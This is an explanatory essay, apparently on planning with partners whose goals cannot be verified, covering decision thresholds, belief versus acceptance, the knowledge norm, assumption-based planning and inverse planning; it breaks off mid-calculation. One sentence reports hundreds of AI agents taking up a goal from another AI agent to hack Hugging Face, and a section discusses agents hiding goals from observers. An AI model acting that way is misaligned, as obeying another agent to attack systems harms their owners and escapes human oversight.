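# Reasoning about other agents' goals when those goals cannot be verified

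## What it means not to know another agent's goal

People who plan to act with others need some view of what those others are trying to achieve, and often have to rely on it before they can check it. A loan is an everyday example. Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues point out that once the borrower has the money, they can return it or keep it, so the lender has to guess in advance what the borrower will do. Philosophers of action, game theorists and computer scientists have all worked on versions of this problem, computer scientists partly because they build machines that must cooperate with strangers.

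Much of the work on planning assumes from the start that other agents' goals are known. In *Multi-Agent Planning with Planning Graph*, Bui and Jamroga sort other agents into collaborative ones, who have exactly the planner's goals, adversarial ones, who aim to stop the planner, and indifferent ones, who fall in between. They offer separate algorithms for these cases and assume, as a simplification, that every agent's goals are public. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) criticises an earlier method for assuming that all agents have identical goals. A planner who cannot make either assumption does not know which of Bui and Jamroga's algorithms to run.

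### Goals, policies and plans

An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Agency comes in degrees. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) places a human, who chooses and revises goals and may pursue them for decades, well above a thermostat, which pursues a temperature and is near the bottom of the scale.

A goal is what an agent is trying to bring about. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish goals from desires and habits. A desire may never affect what an agent does, and a habit may persist after it stops serving any purpose, whereas a goal combines with what the agent knows to guide its behaviour. Psychologists test whether a rat has a goal or merely a habit by moving the water in a maze. If the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they take this as evidence that it had a goal.

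Formal work usually represents a goal with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a reward function assigns one to each step of experience; the agent tries to maximize the total. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) uses a coarser version, in which agents differ only in which outcomes earn them a reward. As Abel and Ho explain, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the preferences it represents, so two agents with very different numbers may have the same goal.

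Reward functions are a convenient stand-in for goals, but they cannot express every goal. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and one way to describe a goal is to sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho recount a 2021 theorem showing that some ways of sorting them cannot come from any reward that depends only on the latest state.

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its goal. Levine gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But if a pizza drone's map wrongly marks a highway as the delivery address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic, and a bystander could easily mistake its goal.

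Plans and intentions come between a goal and an act. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which coordinate a person's activities over time and with other people's. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) distinguishes intentions from desires by noting that he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. Plans are also partial. In Bratman's later lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month requires getting an airline ticket now and rules out a ticket to Paris, but how to get from the airport to her house can be decided later.

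Two agents can have the same plan and different goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* mentions representatives of rival parties who pass a law together, each for reasons that the other finds unacceptable. Suppose the law pays for a dam, which one representative wants because it will protect a town from floods and the other wants because it will bring construction contracts to a home district. Their plans match through the hearings, the amendments and the vote. Then an engineer shows that restoring a wetland would protect the town equally well at a tenth of the price. The first representative drops the dam, while the second fights for it. Plans are partial, and agents use their goals to decide what their plans leave open. A planner who knows a partner's full plan may therefore still be unable to predict what the partner will do in situations the plan doesn't cover.

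### Established and assumed premises

A premise is established when the evidence for it rules out the alternatives that would change the decision at hand. A planner that uses a premise without such evidence is assuming it. Verifying a partner's goal means establishing a premise about that goal.

The definition requires evidence to exclude only the alternatives "that would change the decision at hand", so a claim that a goal is "verified" is incomplete unless it names the decision. Suppose the premise is that the second representative wants flood protection, and the only evidence is a long record of votes for the dam. A colleague counting votes for tomorrow has to exclude only the possibility that the representative wants the bill to fail, and the record may well exclude it. Whether the motive is safety or contracts does not affect the count. The motive would matter a great deal to a colleague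 about to let the same representative negotiate the final text alone, and the record fits both motives equally well. The same evidence can therefore establish the premise for the vote count while leaving it an assumption for the negotiation.

A high probability therefore does not by itself establish another agent's goal. A planner who is 95 per cent sure of a partner's goal may have excellent reason to go ahead. But if the planner would decide differently were the goal something else, and no evidence rules that out, the planner is still relying on an assumption. A planner can also use a premise in a plan without believing it.

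### Why verification may come too late

Four things can prevent an agent from learning another agent's goal before having to commit to a decision. The goal may be private, the other agent's conduct so far may fit several goals, the other agent may gain by hiding its goal, or the goal may change.

The simplest reason for not knowing another agent's goal is that the goal is private. Nobody can observe a goal directly, and an agent may have no occasion to mention it. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents dealt with each other on behalf of two data scientists, Alice and Carol, who each wanted to avoid a third person, Bob. In four of the runs, the two sides had not discussed this shared preference beforehand. In two of these, the agents inferred a motive from the other side's moves on a shared board and message channel. In one of those two, an agent described the pair as "two unstated reasons pointing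 at each other" and proposed that they raise the matter together. In the other two runs, the agents never acted on the idea that the other data scientist might also be avoiding Bob. One agent concluded only that the other data scientist's claim to a task was deliberate, not a misclick, and never asked why she wanted it. Four runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a private goal can be a shared one as well as a rival one, so agents who don't know each other's goals may miss a chance to work together.

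Watching another agent helps reveal its goal only to the extent that different goals lead it to behave differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action gives the example of a person moving her head, who may be signalling agreement or shaking off an insect. The same encyclopedia's *Intention* (2009) describes a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally even though he neither intended nor desired the harm. Someone who wanted the household dead would work the pump in the same way. The two would act differently if the wages stopped, but an observer may not have the chance to test this.

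*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures this kind of ambiguity as a property of the environment. Its "worst case distinctiveness" is the greatest distance an agent can travel along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. If two rooms lie beyond a corridor that forks after ten steps, an agent can walk all ten without revealing which room it is heading for. A planner who has to commit at the sixth step cannot verify the goal by watching, however good the method of inference. Keren and colleagues propose changing the environment. For example, a wall down the middle of the corridor would force the agent to choose at the first step. The measure assumes that the agent takes an optimal path, which a wandering or confused agent will not do.

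A partner with a rival goal often has a reason to hide it. A borrower who means to keep the money, for example, gets it only by looking like one who will repay. How long such an agent can hide its goal from an observer depends on the setting. *Topology of Privacy* (2017) gives a result for an idealised case, a network in which an agent can reach any state it likes. The agent's strategy lists one action for every state except its target, and the observer is given a truthful account of these actions, one at a time. For any target, the agent can find a strategy and an order of disclosure such that every state whose action is still undisclosed remains a possible target. With ten states, the observer still faces two candidates after learning eight of the nine actions. Real agents seldom have this much control over what others learn and when.

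Finally, an agent's goal may change. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) allows for this in its working definition of an agent, whose goal specification may be partial and may evolve. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale, due to Chiappetta and Mahari, for how firmly an AI system holds a purpose. Systems on the second-lowest rung can restate their goals, but others can easily redirect them. Systems one rung higher keep a goal only within a single context or over a short horizon. Levine cites a case from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the site Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent and not from any human. A sound check of such an agent's goal may be worthless a few days later. In Bratman's view, people are steadier because rational planners do not reopen their plans without new information. But a human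 partner may receive new information that the agent planning around them does not have.

### A decision under uncertainty about the goal

Suppose a planner must choose between joining a project with a partner and working alone, without knowing the partner's goal. Joining yields 10 if the partner shares the planner's goal and −20 if the partner has a rival goal. Working alone yields 2 in either case.

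| | Partner shares the goal | Partner has a rival goal |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 | −20 |
| Work alone | 2 | 2 |

The planner cannot verify the goal in time but has a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, that the partner shares it. Call this credence *p*; the credence in a rival goal is then 1 − *p*. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. For joining this is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 30*p* − 20. For working alone it is 2, whatever *p* may be. Joining is better when

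10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 2,

that is, when 30*p* > 22, so when *p* exceeds 22/30, or about 0.73.

Joining has an expected value of −5 at even odds that the goal is shared, +1 at a probability of 0.7, and +4 at 0.8. Working alone brings 2, so joining is the better choice at 0.8 but not at 0.7. The threshold is high because the two possible mistakes differ in size. Joining a rival leaves the planner 22 worse off than working alone, while turning down a partner who shares the goal forfeits only 8. The planner should therefore want odds better than 22 to 8 that the goal is shared. This threshold rises with the harm a rival could do. If the bad outcome were −2, a credence just above one third would be enough; if it were −50, the planner would need about 0.87.

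These payoffs are utilities, not sums of money. Tripling every entry and adding 5 turns the table into 35, −55 and 11, but the threshold remains 22/30 because the preferences are unchanged. The usual defence of expected value rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine sets out. It applies to an agent that can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, does not abruptly reverse its preferences when probabilities shift slightly, and does not change its ranking of two gambles when someone mixes both with the same third one. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The −20 therefore already includes any special dread of the bad outcome, and the planner should not add a further margin for it.

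Game theorists would call the planner's situation one of incomplete information. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) defines a game with complete information as one in which all players know the full rules, including everyone's payoffs. If some players do not, information is incomplete. His example is two competing firms that do not know each other's costs and so cannot work out what profit the other would make at a given price. Harsanyi distinguishes this from imperfect information, which means not knowing some of the moves already made. Poker players have imperfect information because they cannot see one another's cards, but they know that everyone wants to win. The planner could have seen everything the partner ever did and still not know the partner's goal.

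The calculation takes *p* as given, but the planner has to estimate it from the partner's past conduct, its words, or experience with partners of the same kind. It is also doubtful whether one number is enough. Two planners may both settle on 0.75, one after dozens of projects with similar partners and the other on a hunch. The calculation gives both the same result, though a little investigation might change the second planner's estimate. A planner who joins must also organise the work, which is hard to do while treating the purpose of every step as three-quarters likely.

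The table also leaves out the partner's own choice. The partner may face the same decision, unsure whether the planner is a rival. Harsanyi recognized that each player's choice then depends on what it expects the other's payoffs to be, on what it expects the other to expect about its own payoffs, and so on without end. A partner who shares the goal completely may still stay away because its own estimate of *p* is 0.6.

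## Assumed, believed and established premises

A planner who joins the project with a credence of 0.8 that the partner has a particular goal must then draw up a schedule, divide the tasks and decide what to leave to the partner. To do this, most planners temporarily assume that the partner has that goal. Assuming this is different from believing it or knowing it, although all three can lead to the same schedule.

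Suppose a charity is planning vaccination days with a local clinic and wants to reach as many children as possible. The clinic may want that too, or it may mainly want the project's grant money. The charity's director could take any of seven attitudes to the idea that the clinic wants to reach the children.

| Attitude | What it involves | The director and the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Believing something that is true, on good grounds and not by luck | The clinic does want to reach the children, and she believes it because years of accounts show the clinic giving up money to treat more of them |
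| Belief | Taking something to be true | She has met the staff and thinks they care about the children |
| Credence | Finding something likely to a certain degree | She puts the chance at 0.8 |
| Acceptance | Treating something as given when deciding what to do in a particular context | She has private doubts but draws up the rota as if the clinic wants to reach every child |
| Reliance | Planning on something being so | She gives up the charity's own hall for May, counting on the clinic to open its doors to every family |
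| Supposition | Taking something up only to see what follows | She wonders whether a clinic with that goal would open on Sundays, then drops the question |
| Pretence | Acting for show as if something were so | She is sure the clinic is after the money but praises its devotion in a speech to donors |

Acceptance and reliance are close relatives. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, treats them as two names for one attitude.

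### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed the contrast between belief and acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). In Cohen's account, belief is passive. People find themselves believing things to different degrees, from an inkling to complete certainty. Acceptance is a policy that a person either adopts or does not. Someone who accepts a set of premises is committed to accepting whatever she thinks follows from them, though she could believe the same premises without ever coming to believe the conclusion.

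Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors believe or what they accept. A juror who has read a damning newspaper story cannot will away her feeling that the defendant did it, but she can leave the story out of her reasoning about the verdict. Lennertz reports another of Cohen's examples, a lawyer who accepts for professional purposes that a client is not guilty but does not believe it. Similarly, the charity's director cannot raise her credence that the clinic shares her goal from 0.8 to 1 at will, but she can decide to build the rota on that premise.

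Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that acceptance is not belief. Practical pressures can make it reasonable for a person to accept something in one context but not in another, whereas belief, on his account, does not vary with context. He also held that belief aims at the truth, is not normally under a person's direct control, and ought to fit with the person's other beliefs into one consistent picture. Acceptance can reasonably respond to considerations that are not evidence and be a matter of choice, and what a person accepts for one task need not fit with what she accepts for another.

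In one of his cases, the person in charge of a building project gets a price range from each subcontractor and plans on the assumption that all of them will charge the top of their range. If ten subcontractors each quote between 8,000 and 12,000, she budgets for 120,000, though she would be surprised if the bill came to that. If a friend offered her a bet on the final cost, she would do better to guess near 100,000. The likely cost is the same in both situations, but running out of money halfway through a building is much worse than having some left over, while in the bet it is equally bad to guess too high or too low.

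Bratman and Cohen also discuss accepting a close friend's claim out of friendship, even when the evidence, including the friend's own word, does not favour believing it. People often accept a friend's account of his motives in this way.

The builder accepts a premise that is more pessimistic than what she believes, while the lawyer accepts one that is more optimistic. The charity's director can do both with the same clinic. She may accept that it wants to reach every child when she draws up the rota. When drafting the contract, she may accept that it will bill for everything the wording allows. These premises are odd together, but she doesn't need to combine them.

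People cannot accept everything they can imagine. Lennertz points out that they can imagine gravity does not apply to them but cannot accept this, because accepting a premise brings a willingness to reason and act on it.

### Reliance as an alternative to belief

Facundo Alonso's *Planning on a Prior Intention* (2020) argues that a person can plan on a premise without believing it. Bratman, in his early work, and the philosopher David Velleman had both held that such planning requires belief. Alonso imagines that he intends to spend the weekend in Chicago and then learns that airline workers may go on strike. His evidence now supports neither the belief that he will be there nor the belief that he won't, but he may still buy a ticket for Saturday's basketball game. He is then planning on being in Chicago without believing that he will be, so he concludes that another attitude, which he calls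 reliance, must be guiding the plan.

Alonso also claims that even a planner who believes the premise switches to relying on it once it begins to guide a plan. This stronger claim is harder to accept, since a belief could presumably guide a plan and remain a belief. But a planner with an unverified partner needs only the weaker claim, which the Chicago case supports well.

A belief is correct if it is true, whereas reliance, for Alonso, is correct if it offers "sensible guidance", meaning that it steers a person's reasoning in a way that serves her ends. Sometimes this requires truth. A climber who relies on a rope gets down the rock only if the rope holds, but a mathematician who assumes a statement in order to refute it can succeed precisely because the statement is false. As with the rope, relying on a partner's goal usually helps only if the partner really has that goal.

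According to Alonso, a person is justified in relying on a premise only if she has a goal and good reason to think that relying on the premise will serve it. In cases like the rope, she must also lack sufficient evidence that the premise is false, and he suggests that a credence above zero in the premise might be enough to meet this condition. Belief has a stricter standard because it requires sufficient evidence that the premise is true.

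These conditions are easy, perhaps too easy, to meet for a premise about a partner's goal. A rival who hides its goal well leaves no evidence of rivalry, so a planner who knows nothing about a partner could pass the evidential test. Alonso offers the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so one could add a requirement about how much the planner stands to lose.

### The objection that only knowledge will do

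In 2008 Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, defended a strict rule for practical reasoning, on which a person should treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Their rule yields an argument against planning on an unverified goal:

1. A person may treat a proposition as a reason for acting only if she knows it.
2. Someone who plans on the premise that a partner shares her goal treats that proposition as a reason for acting.
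3. Someone who merely assumes the partner's goal does not know it.
4. Therefore nobody may plan on an assumed goal.

The evidence for the rule comes from the way people criticise one another. If Hannah follows a wrong hunch about where a restaurant is, Sarah can complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, since Hannah didn't know the restaurant was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent even if the needle turns out to be fine. Hawthorne and Stanley also describe a woman who holds a ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers her one cent for the ticket. She reasons that she will lose, so the ticket will bring her nothing and she should take the cent. Her reasoning is absurd even though her premise is almost certainly true, and Hawthorne and Stanley explain this by saying that she does not know she will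 lose.

The lottery case raises a concern for anyone who relies on a partner's goal when planning. "The partner shares my goal, so joining will bring 10" has the same form as the ticket holder's reasoning. In the running example, a planner with a credence of 0.7 that the partner shares its goal would join on this reasoning, even though working alone is better.

Littlejohn (2009), in *Must we act only on what we know?*, argues that people may act on things they do not know. In one of his examples, Audrey is unknowingly travelling through an area full of counterfeit dollar bills, and she repays a friend ten dollars with bills that happen to be genuine. On the usual view she does not know that she has repaid the debt, since she is right only by luck, but Littlejohn sees nothing wrong with her acting on the belief that she was repaying it. He also notes that Hannah's belief about the restaurant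 was both a hunch and mistaken, so a much weaker rule than Hawthorne and Stanley's would explain Sarah's complaint. Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, adds the case of scientists who act on theories they believe to be false but close enough to the truth for their purpose. Nobody can know a falsehood, so these scientists break Hawthorne and Stanley's rule.

The lottery case can also be explained without the rule. A one-in-10,000 chance of $5,000 is worth 50 cents on average, so one cent is too little to accept for the ticket. The holder's mistake was to treat a small chance as zero when the decision depended entirely on it.

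Hawthorne and Stanley hold that people who are uncertain can act on probabilities they know. A driver at a fork may turn left because she knows that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left. They insist that this differs from acting on the plain proposition. Someone who thinks rain is very likely takes an umbrella on her walk, while someone who thinks it will rain cancels the walk. On this account, the planner may join a partner at a credence of 0.8, provided that her reason is the known likelihood of a shared goal and not the shared goal itself. *Two Ways to Put Knowledge First* argues that defenders of such rules should give up the idea that what people know determines what it is rational for them to do, because that idea cannot explain why acting on a partial belief is rational.

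The objection fails in both its strict and its relaxed form. Taken strictly, the rule implies that Audrey, the scientists and Bratman's builder acted wrongly, but none of them seems to have done so. If the rule is relaxed so that known likelihoods can serve as reasons, the conclusion no longer follows. The charity's director can know that a shared goal is likely, that the rota will work only if it is based on one answer, and that a mistake in the rota would be easy to correct, and these are her reasons for planning as she does. But the lottery does show that a premise that is safe for one decision can lead to a serious mistake in another.

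### The objection that credences do all the work

Others think that acceptance is unnecessary because credences are enough. Hawthorne and Stanley describe this as the standard picture, in which a rational person maximises expected utility and knowledge has no special part to play. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes a similar line against their rule. People often do not know which choice is best, he observes, and all they can reasonably do is consult the evidence and choose something with a fairly high chance of success and fairly low costs. Acceptance then seems to have nothing to contribute:

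1. A rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, given its credences and utilities.
2. Its credences already reflect all of its evidence, and its utilities reflect everything at stake.
3. If planning on an accepted premise leads to the same choice, the premise has added nothing, and if it leads to another choice, that choice is no better and may be worse.
4. Therefore acceptance is either idle or harmful.

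One reply is that real agents cannot do the calculation. Alonso writes that people lack the time, energy and intellectual resources to assign all the probabilities and utilities it requires. A plan with twenty open yes-or-no questions, of which the partner's goal is only one, has more than a million possible combinations of answers. Bratman's theory of planning starts from the same limits. His essay on acceptance, reprinted in Bratman (1999), opens by describing people as agents "with serious resource limitations" and a need for coordination. Plans help such agents by filtering out options. For example, once the charity has settled on Saturdays, its director no longer needs to consider Tuesdays.

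A defender of credences can grant all this and say that acceptance is an approximation, useful only so far as it leads to the same choices as the full calculation. That seems right, and it means that agents with more computing power should need to accept less. The defender also concedes, however, that acceptance is useful to every agent that actually exists.

Another reply is that planning requires treating some questions as settled. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, traces this idea through Bratman, Velleman and Gilbert Harman, who all hold that forming an intention settles a question in a person's mind and lets her rely on the answer in further planning. A traveller who takes it as settled that he will be in Chicago can buy a ticket for Saturday's game and arrange lunch with a friend on Sunday. Bratman once proposed that a traveller in doubt should make conditional plans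 instead, going to the game if he gets to Chicago and cooking at home if he doesn't. That works well for one doubt, but if he is also unsure about the friend, the weather and the trains, he has sixteen combinations to plan for.

This reply is somewhat weaker than it looks, because a definite act does not require a definite premise. The friend can turn up for lunch because a four-in-five chance of company is good enough. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out the best act for every contingency without ever accepting a premise. So the need for fixed points depends on limited computation too, but here the partner's limits matter as well as the planner's. However powerful the charity's software becomes, it will have to give the volunteers a rota, because they cannot work from a probability distribution.

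In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén shows a problem with replacing acceptance with a rule that treats any premise with a high enough credence, say above 0.9, as settled. Two independent premises with a credence of 0.94 each meet that threshold, but the credence that both are true is only 0.88, which does not. The director could then treat it as settled that the clinic will admit everyone and that the volunteers will come, but not that both will happen, and she needs both to organise a vaccination day. Dellsén's solution is to require that the premises we accept, rather than those we believe, be consistent and closed under logical deduction. He makes the case for premises that people use in trying to understand something, but planners seem to need such a set just as much.

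If a plan rests on ten independent premises, each with a credence of 0.94, the chance that all of them are true is about 54 per cent. For a plan with two such premises, it is about 88 per cent. The two plans look equally firm to a reader unless they state their credences.

Credences sometimes can't settle a decision without acceptance. Suppose the planner's evidence about the partner is so thin that it supports any credence between 0.6 and 0.9. Joining is worth −2 at 0.6 and 7 at 0.9, and working alone is worth 2, so the calculation doesn't determine which option is better. Lennertz, building on work by Sarah Moss, argues that a person in this position should accept some precise probability for the purpose of the decision.

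This risks inconsistency, which Lennertz illustrates with two bets on tomorrow's weather. One loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Nobody with a single credence would refuse both, since the first is worth refusing only if the chance of rain is at least 60 per cent and the second only if it is at most 40 per cent. But someone whose credence ranges from 10 to 80 per cent could refuse the first by relying on the 80 per cent figure and the second by relying on the 10. Lennertz answers that people who keep switching what they accept defeat the purpose of accepting anything. He adds that it is also usually irrational to accept a probability outside the range. Within the range, however, the choice is partly up to the planner, and one who likes the project may be tempted to settle on 0.9.

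The objection is right that an agent should use its credences to decide whether to join, how much to risk and when to reconsider. In the running example, the planner cannot decide whether to join by accepting that the partner shares its goal. On that premise, joining brings 10 and working alone brings 2, so the planner would join even if its credence in the premise were 0.1. Acceptance is useful after that decision, when the planner has to organise the work.

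### How the stakes affect what to accept

In the running example, the planner has a credence of 0.8 that its partner shares its goal. At that credence, joining is worth 4 and working alone is worth 2, so the planner joins and organises the work on the premise that the goal is shared.

Now suppose the partner proposes another project, which is the same except that a rival could do three times as much damage. The −20 becomes −60. Joining is better than working alone when

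10*p* − 60(1 − *p*) > 2,

that is, when 70*p* > 62, so the threshold rises from about 0.73 to 62/70, or about 0.89. The planner's credence is still 0.8, and joining now has an expected value of 8 − 12 = −4. The planner should decline. It has learned nothing new about the partner, and it may carry on with the first project on the premise of a shared goal even as it refuses to rest the second on that premise.

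Philosophers discuss a similar pair of cases about a bank. On Friday, someone considers putting off a visit until Saturday. If little depends on the visit, she can properly reason from the premise that the bank will be open on Saturday, but if missing the bank would be a disaster, she cannot. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath conclude in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that what she knows differs between the two cases. Hawthorne and Stanley argue that waiting is irrational because she doesn't know the bank will be open, and complain that an earlier paper by Fantl and McGrath gets this explanation backwards. Bratman's distinction allows a simpler description, in which her credence is the same in both cases and only what she may reasonably accept changes.

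Stakes can vary within a single project too. If the charity's director is wrong about the clinic, she can change the rota the following week, but she may not get back the vaccine stock or the grant once she has handed them over.

### When an assumption passes for a finding

A person who relies on a premise behaves much like a person who believes it. According to Alonso, both attitudes dispose people to deliberate, plan and act on the premise. After working from an assumption for a few months, people may forget that it was one.

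The most serious form of this mistake begins with a sensible precaution. The director is not sure she can trust the clinic, so her own staff keep the vaccine, sign in every child and pay the clinic for each recorded dose. After the clinic performs perfectly at five sessions in a row, she tells her board that it has proved its commitment to the children. But a clinic that cared only about money would have done the same, because every dose earned it a fee and the charity's staff controlled everything else, which left it no better option than to cooperate.

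Among a hundred clinics like this one, eighty would want to reach the children and twenty would want only the money. All hundred would get through the five supervised sessions without a fault, so the director's credence that this clinic has the right goal should stay at 0.8. If she wrongly assumes that each session would have exposed half of the remaining money-seekers, she will think that fewer than one of the twenty could have lasted through all five, and her credence will rise to about 0.99. That is well above the threshold of 0.89 for the project with a possible loss of 60, so she will join it, although its true expected value is −4.

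The supervision was a good idea, and the sessions provided evidence that the clinic's staff are competent, but no evidence about the clinic's goal. The plan also gives a clinic that cares about the children no chance to show it.

A planner can guard against this by keeping a short record of each such premise. The record should label the premise as assumed, state the context in which the planner accepted it, and say what would lead the planner to withdraw it. The director might write that she is assuming, for the May rota only, that the clinic wants to reach every child, and that she will withdraw the assumption if the clinic turns away families who bring in no fee. Having labelled the premise as assumed, she would not have written "proved" in her report to the board, and because she had accepted it only for the May rota, she would have known to reconsider it before handing over the stock.

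The condition for withdrawal is the hardest part to write and the most useful. Under the supervised plan, the charity's staff admit the families and every child brings in a fee, so the clinic has no occasion to turn anyone away. If the director cannot think of anything the clinic might do under the plan that would count against the assumption, nothing it does under the plan can support it.

### Assumptions as parts of a plan

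Some planning software keeps part of this record automatically. A classical planning program starts with a list of facts, a goal and a set of possible actions, each with preconditions. It looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal, and fails if a precondition does not hold when an action needs it. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Pellier and Fiorino, 2004) gives the example of an agent with work to do behind a locked door. If the key is not in the lock, a classical planner fails, even if the agent could do all the work on the other side. The paper's planner provisionally assumes that the key is available and continues planning. Finding the key becomes a new goal, perhaps for another agent.

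They call the result a conjecture. It is a list of pairs, each of which consists of an action and the assumptions that must hold before the agent can carry it out. In their main example a taxi with no fuel has to take a passenger called Fred from downtown to the park:

| Assumption | Action |
|---|---|
| None | Load Fred downtown |
| The taxi has 10 units of fuel | Drive to the park |
| None | Unload Fred |

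Pellier and Fiorino distinguish several kinds of assumption. The planner may assume a fact that is missing from its knowledge, since it treats missing facts as unknown rather than false. It may assume the opposite of something it knows, for instance that an empty taxi has a passenger, in the hope that a teammate can make this true. It may also ignore a numerical limit, as when a taxi with 5 units of fuel has to make a trip that takes 10. They want as few assumptions as possible, since each one makes work for another agent.

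Other agents then examine the conjecture. In the taxi example, one agent offers fuel, which removes the assumption, but objects that somebody has to pay for the ride. It then adds a payment to repair the plan. The first agent has no money, so a third agent pays. The plan is an acceptable solution once the agents stop objecting and no assumptions remain.

The same format could record an assumption about a partner's goal. The charity's plan might list "book the dates" with no assumption and "let the clinic keep the vaccine" with the assumption that the clinic wants to reach every child. A colleague could then see which steps would still make sense if the clinic turned out to want only the money.

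Pellier and Fiorino's way of removing assumptions works less well for goals. Their agents are teammates, and a teammate who delivers fuel makes the assumption about fuel true, but a clinic that replies "we want to reach every child" does not make the assumption about its goal true. A planner that deleted the assumption on hearing this reply would make the director's mistake in a single step. A planner also cannot always wait until no assumptions remain, because it may have to commit before it can check its partner's goal. It would then have to act with the assumption still marked in the plan, and keep it marked while the work goes well.

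## Estimating goals from what agents do

So far the running example has used an assumed value for the planner's credence that the partner shares its goal. Game theorists and computer scientists calculate this credence by starting with a list of possible goals and revising the probability of each one as the partner acts.

### Types and a common prior

Harsanyi thought the theory of games with incomplete information had progressed slowly because it led to an endless regress of players' expectations about one another's expectations. He replaced the unknown facts about the players with a lottery, held before the game begins, that gives each player a type. A type covers everything private that bears on the player's choices, including its payoffs, its resources and its information about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds. The players then have imperfect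 information, as in a card game, and game theorists already knew how to analyse games of that kind.

Suppose that every player wants either flood protection or construction contracts, like the two representatives who voted for the dam. Out of every 100 pairs that the lottery might produce, the numbers with each combination of goals are:

| | Partner wants flood protection | Partner wants contracts |
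|---|---|---|
| Planner wants flood protection | 30 | 20 |
| Planner wants contracts | 10 | 40 |

A planner who wants flood protection knows it is in the top row, which contains 50 pairs. In 30 of them the partner also wants flood protection, so the planner's credence in a shared goal is 0.6. Joining is then worth 30 × 0.6 − 20 = −2 and working alone is worth 2, so working alone is the best response to this mixture of partners.

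The same table also gives the partner's credences. The left column shows that for a partner who wants flood protection, the planner shares its goal in 30 pairs out of 40, or 0.75. For a partner who wants contracts, the figure is 40 out of 60, or about 0.67. The planner can calculate these credences from the table too, so it doesn't need to guess separately what the partner believes. It can work out that a partner who shared its goal and faced the same payoffs would be just willing to join, since 0.75 is above the threshold of 0.73, even though the planner itself is not. To solve the whole game, a theorist looks for a strategy for each type of each player so that every type does as well as it can against the mixture it faces.

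This requires a complete list of types and a prior, which gives the probability of each combination of types before anyone has acted. Harsanyi assumed that all the players share the same prior, but some sets of beliefs cannot come from any common prior. For example, if the planner thinks that similar people tend to end up in the same projects, as in the table, while the partner thinks that the two goals are unrelated, no single table will produce both sets of credences. Harsanyi called games with such beliefs inconsistent, and argued in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* that in consistent games the common prior is essentially unique. Reinhard Selten suggested a version of the model that also works for inconsistent games. It treats every possible type as a separate player who chooses a strategy, and a lottery then decides which of them play.

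Harsanyi's idea was controversial at the time. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) attributes the dispute to the assumption that players know the true distribution of types beforehand, an account it credits to Selten. The assumption is plausible for two representatives who have sat in the same parliament for years, but it is hard to see where two computer programs that meet once would get a shared distribution.

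### Inverse planning

The prior describes partners in general. To learn about a particular partner, the planner has to use what that partner does, and inverse planning is the usual way to do so. It infers a goal by asking which goal would have made the observed actions sensible:

1. List the goals the partner might have, and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out how valuable each available action would be to an agent who had it.
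3. Convert these values into the probability that such an agent would take each action.
4. When the partner acts, multiply the probability of each goal by the probability of that act under that goal. Then normalise, which means dividing each product by their total so that the results add up to 1.
5. Choose the best response to the new probabilities, and repeat the process after the partner's next act.

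For the third step, most researchers assume that agents are noisily rational. Such agents usually take good actions but sometimes take worse ones, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If *Q*(*a*, *g*) is the value of action *a* to an agent with goal *g*, the rule is

P(*a* | *g*) = exp(*βQ*(*a*, *g*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*b*, *g*)),

where the sum runs over every action *b* that the agent could take. The probability of an action is thus proportional to the exponential of its value. The number *β* says how closely the agent follows the values. At zero it acts at random, and as *β* grows it comes ever closer to always taking the best action.

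Suppose *β* is 1, the planner has made an error in preparatory work, and the partner can either stay late to fix it or go home. For a partner who shares the planner's goal, staying is worth 2.2 more than going home, and the rule gives a probability of 0.9 that it stays. For a rival, staying is worth 0.85 less, and the probability is 0.3. The rival might stay anyway, perhaps because it likes the work or has misjudged its own interests.

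The partner stays. The planner began with a credence of 0.6 in a shared goal and 0.4 in a rival one, so the two products are

0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

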